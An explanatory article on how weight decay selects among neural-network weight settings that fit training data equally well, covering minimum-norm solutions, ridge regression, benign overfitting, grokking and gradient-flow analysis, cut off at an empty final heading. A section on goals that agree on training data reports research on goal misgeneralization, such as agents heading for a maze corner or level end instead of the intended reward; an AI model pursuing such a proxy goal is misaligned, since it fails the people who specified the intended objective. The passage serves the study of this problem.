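# Weight decay and the choice among neural networks that fit the training data equally well

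## Weight decay and networks that fit the same data

Weight decay is a technique from the 1980s for training neural networks, in which every weight shrinks by a small fraction at each training step. Researchers had seen in simulations that it helped networks do well on new data, and *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (Krogh and Hertz, 1991) gave an early mathematical account of why. Part of that account covers networks so large that many different settings of their weights fit the training data perfectly, as is now common. Among settings that fit equally well, weight decay favors those with small weights.

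A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes an input, such as an image or a sentence, multiplies and adds and applies simple nonlinear functions layer by layer, and produces an output. Write w for the list of all the weights and f(x; w) for the output on input x. Training needs a set of examples, each an input xᵢ with a desired output yᵢ, and a training loss L(w), a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones. The squared loss, for instance, adds up (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)² over the examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. It computes the gradient ∇L(w), the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

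w ← w − η∇L(w),

where the learning rate η sets the length of the step.

### Why a large network has many perfect fits

A network is overparameterized when it has more weights than training examples. With n weights and d examples, fitting the data exactly means solving d equations, f(xᵢ; w) = yᵢ, in n unknowns, which leaves n − d degrees of freedom. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) makes this count rigorous for networks with smooth activation functions. If any weight settings give zero loss, together they form a smooth surface, or manifold, of dimension n − d, though the labels may first need an arbitrarily small change. A network with a million weights and ten thousand examples would have a zero-loss set of 990,000 dimensions.

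Cooper showed that a network with one hidden layer can reproduce any set of training labels if that layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples and no two inputs are identical. This includes random labels, so a perfect fit by itself is weak evidence that a network has learned anything general.

At a typical point of the zero-loss set, the loss curves upward in d directions and is flat in the other n − d. Moving the weights in a flat direction leaves all training predictions unchanged. Some of this freedom is trivial, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 100 neurons has 100! such orderings. In a network just large enough to fit its data, these reorderings can be isolated points. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves that one extra neuron per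 layer is enough to join them into a single connected zero-loss manifold.

### The penalty and the update

The parameter norm ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared weights, the ordinary length of w as a vector. Weight decay amounts to adding a charge for length to the training loss:

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The constant λ sets the strength of the charge. The gradient of the second term is λw, so a step of gradient descent on this penalized loss is

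w ← w − η(∇L(w) + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w).

With weight decay, each step of gradient descent multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, a number just below one, and adds the usual update from the training loss. Here η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, each step shrinks the weights by one part in ten thousand, so a weight with no influence on the training loss would fall to about 37% of its starting value after 10,000 steps. The textbook chapter *Weight Decay* notes that, for plain gradient descent, this shrinkage is algebraically identical to adding a penalty on squared weights to the loss. The two differ for optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight. With these optimizers, engineers often use decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights directly.

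Weight decay of one part in ten thousand has little effect while the training loss is still steep, but it matters at a perfect fit, where ∇L(w) = 0. Shrinkage that moves the weights off the zero-loss set raises the loss, and the resulting gradient pushes them back, but nothing opposes shrinkage along a flat direction, however small λ is.

A model with two weights makes this concrete. Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, use f(x; w) = w₁w₂x with a single training example, x = 1 and y = 1. The perfect fits form the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Suppose that training has arrived at (10, 0.1). Decay shrinks both weights by the same fraction, and their product drops slightly below 1. The data gradient restores the product, but almost entirely by raising w₂, because the output at this point is a hundred times more sensitive to w₂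 than to w₁. The net result is a slightly smaller w₁ and a slightly larger w₂. Over many steps the weights slide along the curve toward (1, 1), where the squared norm is 2 instead of 100.01. The value of λ governs how fast they slide and has little effect on where they stop. (With the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the resting point has w₁w₂ = 1 − λ, a hair short of an exact fit.)

Whittle and colleagues also give a short general proof, which in the case of the squared norm runs as follows. Let w_λ minimize the penalized loss and let v be any perfect fit. Because w_λ is the minimizer, its penalized loss is at most that of v:

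L(w_λ) + (λ/2)‖w_λ‖² ≤ (λ/2)‖v‖².

The loss is never negative, so ‖w_λ‖ ≤ ‖v‖. The same inequality gives L(w_λ) ≤ (λ/2)‖v‖², which vanishes as λ goes to zero. In the limit, the minimizer is therefore a minimum-norm solution, meaning that it fits the data perfectly and no other perfect fit has a smaller norm. There can be ties, as between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) above. The proof applies to the minimizer of the penalized loss, which gradient descent on a nonlinear network need not find.

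### Squared loss and cross-entropy

This argument requires a perfect fit at finite weights. Squared loss allows one, but cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, does not.

With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, the cross-entropy loss on an example is log(1 + exp(−y f(x; w))). The margin, in its two-class form, is y f(x; w). It is positive when the network classifies the example correctly, and it grows with the network's confidence. The loss is 0.69 at margin 0, about 0.05 at margin 3 and about 0.00005 at margin 10, but it never reaches zero. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights typically raises every margin and lowers the loss further, so gradient descent without decay never converges and the weights grow without limit. For this reason, *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025)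 excludes perfectly separable classification from its theory of grokking (a late rise in test accuracy, long after a perfect fit).

With decay, the gain from larger margins meets the charge for larger weights. The cleanest analysis covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by cᵃ for some fixed a. A network with a layers, no bias terms and the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values by zero, has this property. Its normalized margin γ is its smallest margin on the training set divided by ‖w‖ᵃ. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Regularization Matters*, offer the approximation

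penalized loss ≈ exp(−‖w‖ᵃγ) + λ‖w‖²

Wei and colleagues also allow other powers of the norm in the penalty. At any given norm, a larger normalized margin γ means a lower loss, so among networks that classify the training data correctly, weight decay favors those with a larger γ. Wei and colleagues proved that as the weight decay strength λ goes to zero, the normalized margin of the global minimizer converges to the largest that the architecture allows. For example, suppose two two-layer networks both have a smallest margin of 10, but one has norm 5 and the other has norm 8. The normalized margin of a two-layer network is its smallest margin divided by the square of its norm, which gives 10/25 = 0.40 for the first and 10/64 ≈ 0.16 for the second. Scaled down to norm 5, the second network would have a smallest margin of only about 3.9.

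Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, treat both losses in one framework. They study training on a sequence of tasks, where the first task, starting from zero, is ordinary weight decay. With squared loss, the minimizing weights approach an exact fit of least norm as λ goes to zero. With two-class cross-entropy loss, only their direction converges, while their length grows like (log(1/λ))^(1/a). This growth is slow enough that cutting λ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ lengthens the weights of a two-layer network by a factor of only about 1.4. A classifier's raw parameter norm therefore means little without the margins its weights achieve.

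### Weights, function and training behavior

A statement about a network's weights is different from a statement about what the network does, though the two are easy to confuse. The weights, the list w, determine the network's function, which is its output on every possible input. The function in turn determines the training behavior, which is the output on the training inputs alone. However, different weights can give the same function, and different functions can give the same training behavior.

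In the model w₁w₂x, every perfect fit computes the same function, f(x) = x, so weight decay changes the weights a great deal without changing the function. In an example from *Weight Decay*, the choice of weights does change the function. A linear model predicts from the readings x₁ and x₂ of two thermometers hanging side by side. If the thermometers agreed exactly in every training example, the weights (1, 1) and (501, −499) would give identical training outputs. Their squared norms are 2 and 500,002, so even at λ = 0.0001 the penalties are 0.0001 and about 25. If the first thermometer then reads a tenth of a degree too high, the output shifts by 0.1 with the smaller weights and by about 50 with the larger ones.

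Whittle and colleagues point out that moving a network's weights along a flat direction leaves the training loss unchanged but can drastically change predictions on unseen inputs. Weight decay acts only on the weights, so it influences the function only because some functions need larger weights than others.

Models that perform almost equally well on familiar inputs can differ greatly on others. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. The runs had the same starting weights and differed only in the random seed, which affected the order of the data and which units were randomly switched off during training. On held-out audiobook speech, the six word error rates lay within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings,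 they spread over 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest error there. The difference was smaller for a larger model trained with three seeds, whose error rates spread over 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. These runs made a single pass through the data and are not exact fits, and the experiment did not vary weight decay. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) make a related theoretical point in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*. In overparameterized learning, they write, knowing which functions a network could represent is often not enough to separate good solutions from bad ones, and researchers have turned their attention to the training process that determines which solution is reached.

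### Goals that agree on the training data

Networks that fit the same training data can differ in what they are trying to do. Here, a system's goal is what its behavior competently brings about across situations, including unfamiliar ones. A goal in this sense is a property of the function a network computes, so two networks with different weights but the same function have the same goal. Having a goal doesn't imply that the network has desires or represents its aims internally in any particular way. Langosco and colleagues took a similar approach in 2022. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarizes their definition as saying that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) misgeneralizes its goal when its behavior is better explained as goal-directed than as not goal-directed, yet it earns low reward by the intended measure.

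Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, illustrate the problem with a mouse in a maze. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, which in training is usually in the top-left corner. The proxy goal of going to the corner matches the intended goal only in those mazes. When the cheese is in the corner, every best route to the corner is also a best route to the cheese, so the maze provides no training signal against the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if mazes that distinguish the two goals are rare enough, relative to how closely training approaches the optimum, then some policy that counts as successful in training fully pursues the proxy after deployment. Researchers have seen similar behavior in the video game CoinRun, where trained agents ran past a coin that had been moved and continued to the end of the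 level.

The theorem shows that such a policy is possible. By design, it leaves out training biases such as weight decay, which affect whether a given run produces the corner-seeker or the cheese-seeker. Whether weight decay matters here depends on which zero-loss solution it selects, whether a real training run reaches that solution, and what the solution does on unfamiliar inputs.

Krogh and Hertz argued in 1991 that when training reaches a valley of weight settings that all fit the data perfectly, a small weight decay picks the setting with the smallest norm. They added that a nonlinear network may have other valleys, disconnected from the one that contains the true solution. They conceded that no general proof makes the smallest-norm point the best choice for nonlinear networks, and defended it on philosophical grounds as the one "Ockham would probably have chosen." In their experiment,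 a network of about 8,400 weights learned to pronounce English words, and decay with λ = 0.00008 clearly reduced its error on 1,000 words outside the training set. Those words came from the same database as the training words, so the result is evidence about new inputs that resemble the training data.

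## Minimum-norm solutions in linear models

For a model that is linear in its weights, a few lines of algebra show which perfect fit training reaches, with or without weight decay. Such a model predicts f(x; w) = x·w, the sum of the input features, each multiplied by its weight. The features may be complicated functions of some raw input, as long as training does not change them. From here on, n is the number of training examples and p is the number of weights. The training inputs form the rows of an n × p matrix X, the desired outputs form a vector y, and a perfect fit is a solution of Xw = y. Assume that p > n and that no training input is a weighted sum of the others, so that perfect fits exist for any y.

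Every weight vector is the sum of two perpendicular parts: a row-space part, which is a weighted sum of the training inputs, and a null-space part, which is perpendicular to all of them and so has no effect on any training prediction. Any two perfect fits have the same row-space part and differ only in their null-space parts.

### Training without decay

The gradient of the squared loss ½‖Xw − y‖² is Xᵀ(Xw − y), a sum of the training inputs weighted by the model's errors on them. Gradient descent therefore moves the weights only within the row space, and the null-space part keeps its starting value. If the learning rate is small enough, the row-space part converges to the only value that fits the data. That value is X⁺y, where X⁺ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of X. With w₀ for the starting weights and P for the projection onto the null space, training ends at

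w = X⁺y + Pw₀.

Of all the weight vectors that fit the data perfectly, training finds the one closest to the starting weights w₀. The change from w₀ to this solution lies in the row space of the data matrix. Any other perfect fit differs from this solution by a vector perpendicular to the row space, so it is farther from w₀. Training therefore projects w₀ onto the set of perfect fits.

The vector X⁺y is the minimum-norm solution, because any other perfect fit is X⁺y + v for some null-space vector v and has squared norm ‖X⁺y‖² + ‖v‖². Hastie, Montanari and colleagues point out in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) that gradient descent from w₀ = 0 converges to X⁺y. A linear model that starts at zero therefore needs no weight decay to find the minimum-norm solution. With a random start, gradient descent alone never removes Pw₀, the null-space component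 of the initial weights.

### Training with decay

Ridge regression is the statisticians' name for least squares with a penalty on the squared weights. Setting the gradient of the penalized loss, Xᵀ(Xw − y) + λw, to zero gives

w_λ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y.

The ridge solution can be written as Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y. This is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it has no component in the null space of X for any λ > 0. As λ goes to zero, it converges to Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, which is X⁺y.

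The same split gives the time course. For small steps, let t be the number of steps times the learning rate. The weights then follow dw/dt = −Xᵀ(Xw − y) − λw. The first term has no null-space part, so the null-space part v obeys dv/dt = −λv, and

v(t) = exp(−λt) v(0).

In the row space, the weights converge at rates s² + λ, where the values of s² are the nonzero eigenvalues of XᵀX. In the null space, they decay at rate λ. If the smallest s² is 1 and λ is 0.001, the null-space part takes about a thousand times as long to settle as the slowest row-space part.

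The solution depends on the order in which λ goes to zero and training time goes to infinity. It is X⁺y + Pw₀ if λ goes to zero first, and X⁺y if training time goes to infinity first. Boursier and colleagues prove a similar two-phase result for nonlinear networks and associate grokking with cases in which these two solutions differ.

### An example with three weights

In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) trained a model with three weights on a single example, with input (1, 1, 1) and target 3. From each of four starting points, the weights first moved to the plane where the model fits the example perfectly, w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 3, and then moved straight to (1, 1, 1).

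If the weights start at (4, −1, 3), the model predicts 6, which is 3 too high. The gradient is a multiple of (1, 1, 1), so fitting the example lowers each weight by 1. The weights reach (3, −2, 2), which is (1, 1, 1) plus the null-space vector (2, −3, 1). Decay then shrinks that vector. For very small λ, the weights at time t after the fit are (1, 1, 1) + exp(−λt)(2, −3, 1).

| Stage | Weights | Squared norm | Prediction for (1, 1, 1) | Prediction for (1, 0, 0) |
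|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (4, −1, 3) | 26 | 6 | 4 |
| After fitting | (3, −2, 2) | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| λt = 0.69 | (2, −0.5, 1.5) | 6.5 | 3 | 2 |
| End | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The prediction for the unseen input (1, 0, 0) falls from 3 to 1 while the training prediction stays at 3. (With a finite λ the training prediction rests slightly lower, at 9/(3 + λ).)

Musat describes the outcome as learning to add three numbers from the single example 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The example equally fits the rule "three times the first number," which has weights (3, 0, 0). If that is the true rule, the right answer for (1, 0, 0) is 3, and weight decay replaces a correct prediction with a wrong one.

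### Absent directions, units and the choice of norm

Because the minimum-norm weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs, the model outputs zero for any input perpendicular to all of them. In the example, the model outputs 5 for the input (1, −1, 0) before decay and 0 after it. Likewise, a feature that was zero in every training example ends with a weight of zero. The training data provide no evidence for these zeros, which are correct only if the true rule does not depend on those directions. Without decay, the random starting weights would determine the model's response in those directions.

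The minimum-norm solution also depends on the units of measurement. Suppose the first feature is a length, and its units change from centimeters to millimeters. The training input becomes (10, 1, 1), and the minimum-norm weights become 3/102 times (10, 1, 1), or about (0.294, 0.029, 0.029). The unseen input, now (10, 0, 0), gets a prediction of 2.94 instead of 1, although it describes the same object. A feature with larger numbers needs a smaller weight to have the same effect, so the minimum-norm solution relies on it more. When least squares has a unique solution, its predictions are the same in any units.

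This preference for large features can produce a useless model. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, studied a classification problem in which one core feature equals the label, +1 or −1, times a small number ε, and the other features are pure noise. The weight on the core feature is a product uv of two trainable numbers, and the rest of the model is linear. When there are more noise features than examples and ε is small, weight decay drives the model to the minimum-norm fit that uses only the noise features. Its test accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. Weight decay favors this fit because its norm is much smaller than that of a fit through the core feature. With ε = 0.01, fitting the labels through the core feature requires u² + v² of at least 200, while the fit through the noise has a squared norm of only about 1 with 400 examples and 800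 noise features.

Other norms select other solutions. The sum of absolute weights, for instance, is 3 for both (1, 1, 1) and (3, 0, 0), so it doesn't favor spreading the weight evenly as the sum of squares does. In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) show how much can depend on the choice of norm. They consider noiseless problems with far more features than examples, in which only a small fraction of the features matter, and construct a family of norms that blend the sum of absolute weights with the largest absolute weight in proportions set by a number κ. The minimum-norm solution fits the training data exactly whether κ is below or above 1, but in the limit of large problems it recovers the true weights if κ is below 1 and does no better than always predicting zero if κ is above 1.

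### When fitting noise does little harm

Real labels usually contain noise, and a perfect fit reproduces it. Suppose each label is x·w* plus noise of variance σ², where w* is the best possible weight vector. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) works out when the minimum-norm solution still predicts almost as well as w*, a situation the paper calls benign overfitting.

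The answer depends mainly on how much the inputs vary in each direction. Let μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions (the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix). Two effective ranks describe the directions beyond the first k:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} μ_i) / μ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} μ_i)² / Σ_{i>k} μ_i².

If the remaining variances are all equal, both ranks equal the number of remaining directions. If a few of them dominate, both ranks are small. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant. Overfitting is benign if three ratios go to zero as the number of examples n grows:

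r₀/n → 0, k*/n → 0 and n/R_{k*} → 0.

The first condition requires the total variance, measured in units of the largest variance, to be small compared with the number of examples, n. The model can then recover the part of w* that matters for prediction. The second requires the number of high-variance directions to be small relative to n. The third requires the remaining low-variance directions to far outnumber the examples, with their variance spread fairly evenly. The minimum-norm solution distributes most of the noise across these many directions. New inputs have only a small component along each of them, so the noise hardly affects predictions. Up to constant factors, the noise adds σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}) to the expected error.

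For example, if there are 1,000 training examples, 10 directions of variance 1 and a million directions of variance 0.0001, then r₀ = 110, k* = 10 and R_{k*} = 1,000,000. The three ratios are therefore 0.11, 0.01 and 0.001.

Benign overfitting is rare when the variances are a fixed infinite sequence. Bartlett and colleagues show that it can occur when the variances are proportional to 1/(k ln²(k + 1)), but not when they are proportional to 1/k², which falls too fast. Benign overfitting is much more common in finite spaces whose dimension grows faster than the number of examples. These results assume that the inputs are built from independent components. For norms other than the Euclidean norm, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that Gaussian and non-Gaussian data can behave very differently.

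Inputs that vary equally in all directions never meet the conditions. In that case r₀ and R₀ both equal p, so the first condition requires p to be much smaller than n and the third requires it to be much larger. Hastie and colleagues give the error for this case when n and p are large, with unit variances:

error ≈ ‖w*‖²(1 − n/p) + σ² n/(p − n).

The first term comes from the part of w* that lies in the null space, which the minimum-norm solution sets to zero. The second comes from noise and becomes very large when p is only slightly larger than n. With ‖w*‖² = 5 and σ² = 1, always predicting zero has an error of 5. The minimum-norm solution has an error of about 10.5 at p = 1.1n, 3.5 at p = 2n and 4.6 at p = 10n. If ‖w*‖² is no larger than σ², predicting zero has a lower error at every p > n.

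Hastie and colleagues also found that, with equal variances, ridge regression with a well-chosen positive λ always beats the limit λ → 0. So when labels are noisy, there is often reason to use more decay than is needed to choose among perfect fits. But when w* lies along the high-variance directions, the limit can be best.

### Grokking in linear regression

A perfect fit with a leftover null-space part v usually does worse than the minimum-norm solution. *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for inputs with unit variance in every direction, a v pointing in a random direction adds its squared length to the expected error. This depends on v being random, since a v that happened to match the missing part of w* would lower the error. Random starting weights leave a random v, which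 weight decay removes only slowly.

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, turned this into the first complete proof of grokking in ridge regression. They assume noiseless labels from a linear rule, random starting weights, many more weights than examples, and enough examples for the size of w*. Let t₁ be the last step at which the training error is above a chosen threshold, and t₂ the first step at which the test error falls to a second threshold. They prove that

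t₁ ≤ C₁ n/(η s²) and t₂ ≥ C₂/(ηλ),

where s² is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XᵀX. The factors C₁ and C₂ grow with the logarithm of the variance of the starting weights. Since λ appears only in the second bound, a small enough λ makes the delay as long as one likes. The test error nevertheless becomes small in the end.

The experiments by Xu and colleagues matched the predicted scaling. In the default setting, with 100 examples, 1,000 weights, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the bounds imply that the model fits the training data before about step 1,500 and reaches good test error after about step 12,000. However, the features have variance 1/1,000 and w* has length 1, so a model that always predicts zero has a test error of 0.001, already below the paper's threshold of 0.01 for good generalization. The late improvement comes from erasing the random starting weights and doesn't require the model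 to have found the rule. More generally, once a linear model has fit its data, a small weight decay changes almost nothing except what remains of the starting weights. It can't build new features, as training can in a nonlinear network.

Xu and colleagues leave noisy labels as an open problem. They caution that an arbitrarily small weight decay might prevent generalization entirely when no linear rule fits the labels exactly.

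### Momentum and the part of the null space that matters

With momentum, each training step also repeats a fraction β of the previous step. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved this case exactly for linear models. If the decay enters through the gradient of the penalized loss, each null-space coordinate q follows

q_{k+1} = (1 + β − ηλ)q_k − βq_{k−1},

where k counts steps. For weak decay, q shrinks by a fraction of about ηλ/(1 − β) per step, so the time scale is (1 − β)/(ηλ) steps. Momentum speeds up the decay because a steady push in one direction accumulates to 1/(1 − β) times its size. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, the time scale is 10,000 steps without momentum and 1,000 steps with β = 0.9. Decoupled weight decay bypasses this accumulation and keeps the time scale of 1/(ηλ). In Kim's test with β = 0.95, it was about 21 times slower.

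More momentum helps until roughly β = 1 − 2√(ηλ), beyond which the null-space part begins to oscillate. Muscarnera and colleagues recommend using this value after the fit, when it reduces the number of steps to about the square root of what plain gradient descent needs. In the example above, that means β = 0.98 and on the order of 100 steps instead of 10,000.

Only part of the null space affects test error. Kim uses the term "grokking subspace" for the null-space directions that change predictions on some possible inputs. The remaining directions change no predictions. One of Kim's synthetic models has 60 weights and features that span 20 dimensions. Eight training examples fix 8 directions, which leaves 12 in the grokking subspace and 40 with no effect on any prediction. All 52 null-space directions shrink at the same rate, but only the 12 contribute to the late change in test error. When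 Kim enlarged the weights' component in the grokking subspace after the fit, training predictions stayed the same and the delay before the change in test error grew by about 480 steps for each factor of e (about 2.7), as the theory predicts.

Kim also shows that the late change in test error is not always an improvement, because the error can fall below its final value and then rise toward it. In the three-weight example, suppose the true weights are (2, −0.5, 1.5), which also fit the training example. Decay brings the model to exactly these weights at λt = 0.69 and then moves it on to (1, 1, 1), where its predictions are worse. Stopping at λt = 0.69 would have given a perfect model, but nothing in the training data indicates when to stop.

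## How weight decay moves a network that already fits its data

After a linear model fits its data, weight decay only erases what remains of the starting weights. In a nonlinear network, the set of weights with zero loss is usually curved, so the directions that leave the loss unchanged vary from point to point, and moving along them can change the features that the hidden layers compute. Boursier and colleagues proved that for small λ, training still has two phases, in which the network first fits the data quickly and then moves slowly along the zero-loss set toward smaller norm.

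Their theorem concerns gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps:

dw/dt = −∇L(w) − λw,

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate.

### The fit

Take two runs from the same starting weights w₀, one with decay and one without. At first they differ only by the small push −λw. The gap between them can grow, because slightly different weights have slightly different gradients. Let c bound how quickly the gradient changes from place to place, and let R bound the size of the weights along the way. Then the gap at time t is at most

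λ t exp(ct) R.

At any fixed time, this bound goes to zero as λ does. The run with decay therefore follows the run without it for a time of order log(1/λ), which is long enough to get arbitrarily close to the zero-loss set. In the proof, the first phase ends and the second begins at t = log(1/λ)/(2c). With c = 1 and λ = 0.001, this is about 3.5, and decay alone would have shrunk a weight by less than half a percent by then.

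### The slide

Decay needs a time of order 1/λ to have a sizable effect, so the second phase is easier to follow on a slow clock, τ = λt:

dw/dτ = −w − (1/λ)∇L(w).

As λ shrinks, the loss term grows without limit everywhere except on the zero-loss set, and it holds the weights there. Only the part of −w that points along the set still moves them. In the limit the weights follow

dw/dτ = −P(w)w, starting from Φ(w₀).

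Here Φ(w₀) is the point where training without decay would have ended, and P(w) is the perpendicular projection onto the kernel of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The kernel consists of the flat directions, in which the loss has no curvature. With squared loss, the Hessian at a perfect fit is proportional to JᵀJ, where J holds the derivatives of the training outputs with respect to the weights. JᵀJv is zero exactly when Jv is zero, so the flat directions are exactly those along which no training output changes to first order.

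The proof tracks Φ(w), the point that training without decay would reach from the current weights w. The loss gradient moves w along a path that leads to this same point, so only decay can change Φ(w). On the zero-loss set, the derivative of Φ is the projection P. Because w stays close to Φ(w) throughout the second phase, both follow the equation above.

The model f(x; w) = w₁w₂x, which fits the data perfectly wherever w₁w₂ = 1, can be solved exactly. As weight decay moves the weights along this curve, w₁² − w₂² shrinks as exp(−2τ). Starting from (10, 0.1), the weights reach (3.69, 0.27) at τ = 1, (1.51, 0.66) at τ = 2 and (1.06, 0.94) at τ = 3. The squared norm falls from 100.01 to 13.7, 2.7 and 2.02 at these times.

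As in a linear model, the limits λ → 0 and t → ∞ can't be swapped. If λ goes to zero first, the weights end at (10, 0.1) without sliding, but if t goes to infinity first, they slide all the way to (1, 1). The bound on the gap between the two runs allows this difference because, for any fixed λ, its exp(ct) factor makes it large as t grows.

### The direction of steepest decrease

The slide follows −P(w)w, the direction along the zero-loss set in which the norm falls fastest. Musat reached this conclusion independently by studying the loss gradient near the set. At a small distance δ from the set, the gradient has a size of order δ, but its component along the set is only of order δ². The gradient therefore pushes the weights back almost perpendicularly and barely affects the slide. The weights also cannot move far from the set, because gradient flow never increases the penalized loss. After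 a perfect fit with weights v, the training loss therefore stays below (λ/2)‖v‖².

Musat tested the prediction on addition modulo 11, in which a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 11. Musat trained five two-layer ReLU networks, each with 128 hidden units, using λ = 0.0001. Throughout training, Musat compared the actual movement of the weights over ten steps with the predicted direction. To compute that direction, Musat ran 100 steps without decay to find a nearby perfect fit, then projected −w onto the flat directions there. The two directions agreed best during the late drop in test loss, when, according to the theory, decay drives all the learning. The test set had only seven pairs of numbers, so the experiment is better evidence about the direction of movement than about generalization.

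### What the theorem assumes

Boursier and colleagues assume that the loss has three continuous derivatives and that the training path without decay stays bounded and ends on a smooth manifold of local minima. The loss must have the same number of flat directions everywhere on this manifold, and its curvature in the other directions must stay above some positive constant. They also assume some milder technical conditions. The minima need not have zero loss, so if training gets stuck at a higher loss, decay moves the weights along that set of minima in the same way.

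ReLU networks violate the smoothness condition because their output has kinks as a function of the weights. Classifiers that separate their training data violate boundedness. Saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction, are a smaller worry because gradient descent avoids typical ones from almost every starting point.

Degenerate points, where the number of flat directions jumps, are harder to dismiss. If the target in the model w₁w₂x is 0 instead of 1, the zero-loss set is w₁w₂ = 0, two lines that cross at the origin. On either line, decay moves the weights straight toward the crossing, where the set is no longer a manifold. Musat proved that for smooth networks, whatever the inputs, almost every choice of targets gives a zero-loss set without degenerate points. However, "almost every" refers to targets chosen at random, and targets that follow a simple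 rule can be exceptions.

### Where the slide ends

Under the theorem's assumptions, the final weights approach stationary points of the norm as λ goes to zero, but not necessarily the minimum-norm solution. At a stationary point, no small move within the zero-loss set reduces the norm to first order. If the slide leads to a strict local minimum of the norm, training with a small enough λ ends near that point. Which local minimum this is can depend on where training starts.

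Consider a three-layer network with two separate paths,

f(x; w) = a₁b₁c₁x₁ + a₂b₂c₂x₂,

and a single training example with input (1, 2) and target 1. Its zero-loss set has no degenerate points. One local minimum of the norm has a₁ = b₁ = c₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere, so it computes x₁ and has squared norm 3. Another uses only the second path, with three weights of about 0.79. It computes x₂/2 and has squared norm 1.89. On the unseen input (1, 0), the predictions are 1 and 0.

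Suppose that the weights within each path are positive and equal. If the first path supplies more than 80% of the output at the end of the fit, decay shuts down the second path and training ends at a squared norm of 3. If it supplies less than 80%, training ends at a squared norm of 1.89. To get from the first minimum to the second, the weights would have to pass through fits with a norm even larger than at the first, and weight decay never takes them there. The second path can fit the data with a smaller norm because its input feature has larger values, but decay still shuts it down if the network starts out relying heavily enough on the first path.

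### Two experiments

Boursier and colleagues tested the two-phase picture on matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a matrix. They generated a random 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, meaning that all its columns are combinations of the same three vectors, and revealed half of its entries. The model was a product UVᵀ of two 20 × 10 matrices, so it had 400 weights to fit 200 entries, and its rank could be as high as 10. They drew the starting weights from a standard normal distribution and set λ to 0.001.

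By about t = 1, the model fit the visible entries, but it had large singular values (the strengths of a matrix's independent components) and a high error on the full matrix. From about t = 100, all but three singular values began to decay toward zero, while the remaining three approached those of the true matrix. By about t = 10,000, the norm was much lower, the training loss was still close to zero, and the product matched the true matrix. Once the model fits the data, weight decay reduces ‖U‖² + ‖V‖², which favors low-rank matrices.

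The theorem only partly covers this success. At a typical perfect fit, small changes in the weights can move the 200 visible entries in 200 independent ways. When U and V both have rank 3, small changes can move the product in only 3 × (20 + 20 − 3) = 111 independent ways, so the final point is degenerate. The training targets are also among the exceptions to Musat's result, because they come from a low-rank matrix. The theorem describes the slide while it stays away from degenerate points. Boursier and colleagues leave convergence to those points as an open problem.

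Their other experiment used a ReLU network, which the theorem doesn't cover because the ReLU function has a kink. The network had one input and 100 hidden units, and it was trained on 10 points from a function that is a sum of three ReLU units. The starting weights had variance 4, and λ was again 0.001. By t = 1 the network fit the points almost perfectly, but its norm was large and it predicted poorly between them. The norm began to fall around t = 1/λ = 1,000, and by about t = 100,000 the network had reached a fit with a much smaller norm and a much lower test error. Its graph also had fewer kinks, as expected of a low-norm fit.

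In both experiments, the true rule was simple in the sense that a network could represent it with a small norm. The theorem does not cover test error, and the same movement toward a smaller norm could lead away from the true rule, as it can in linear models. A low norm may also not be enough. Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026) argue in *Grokking as Structural Inference* that a transformer's attention must also reach the tokens that determine the answer.

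### How shrinking weights changes features

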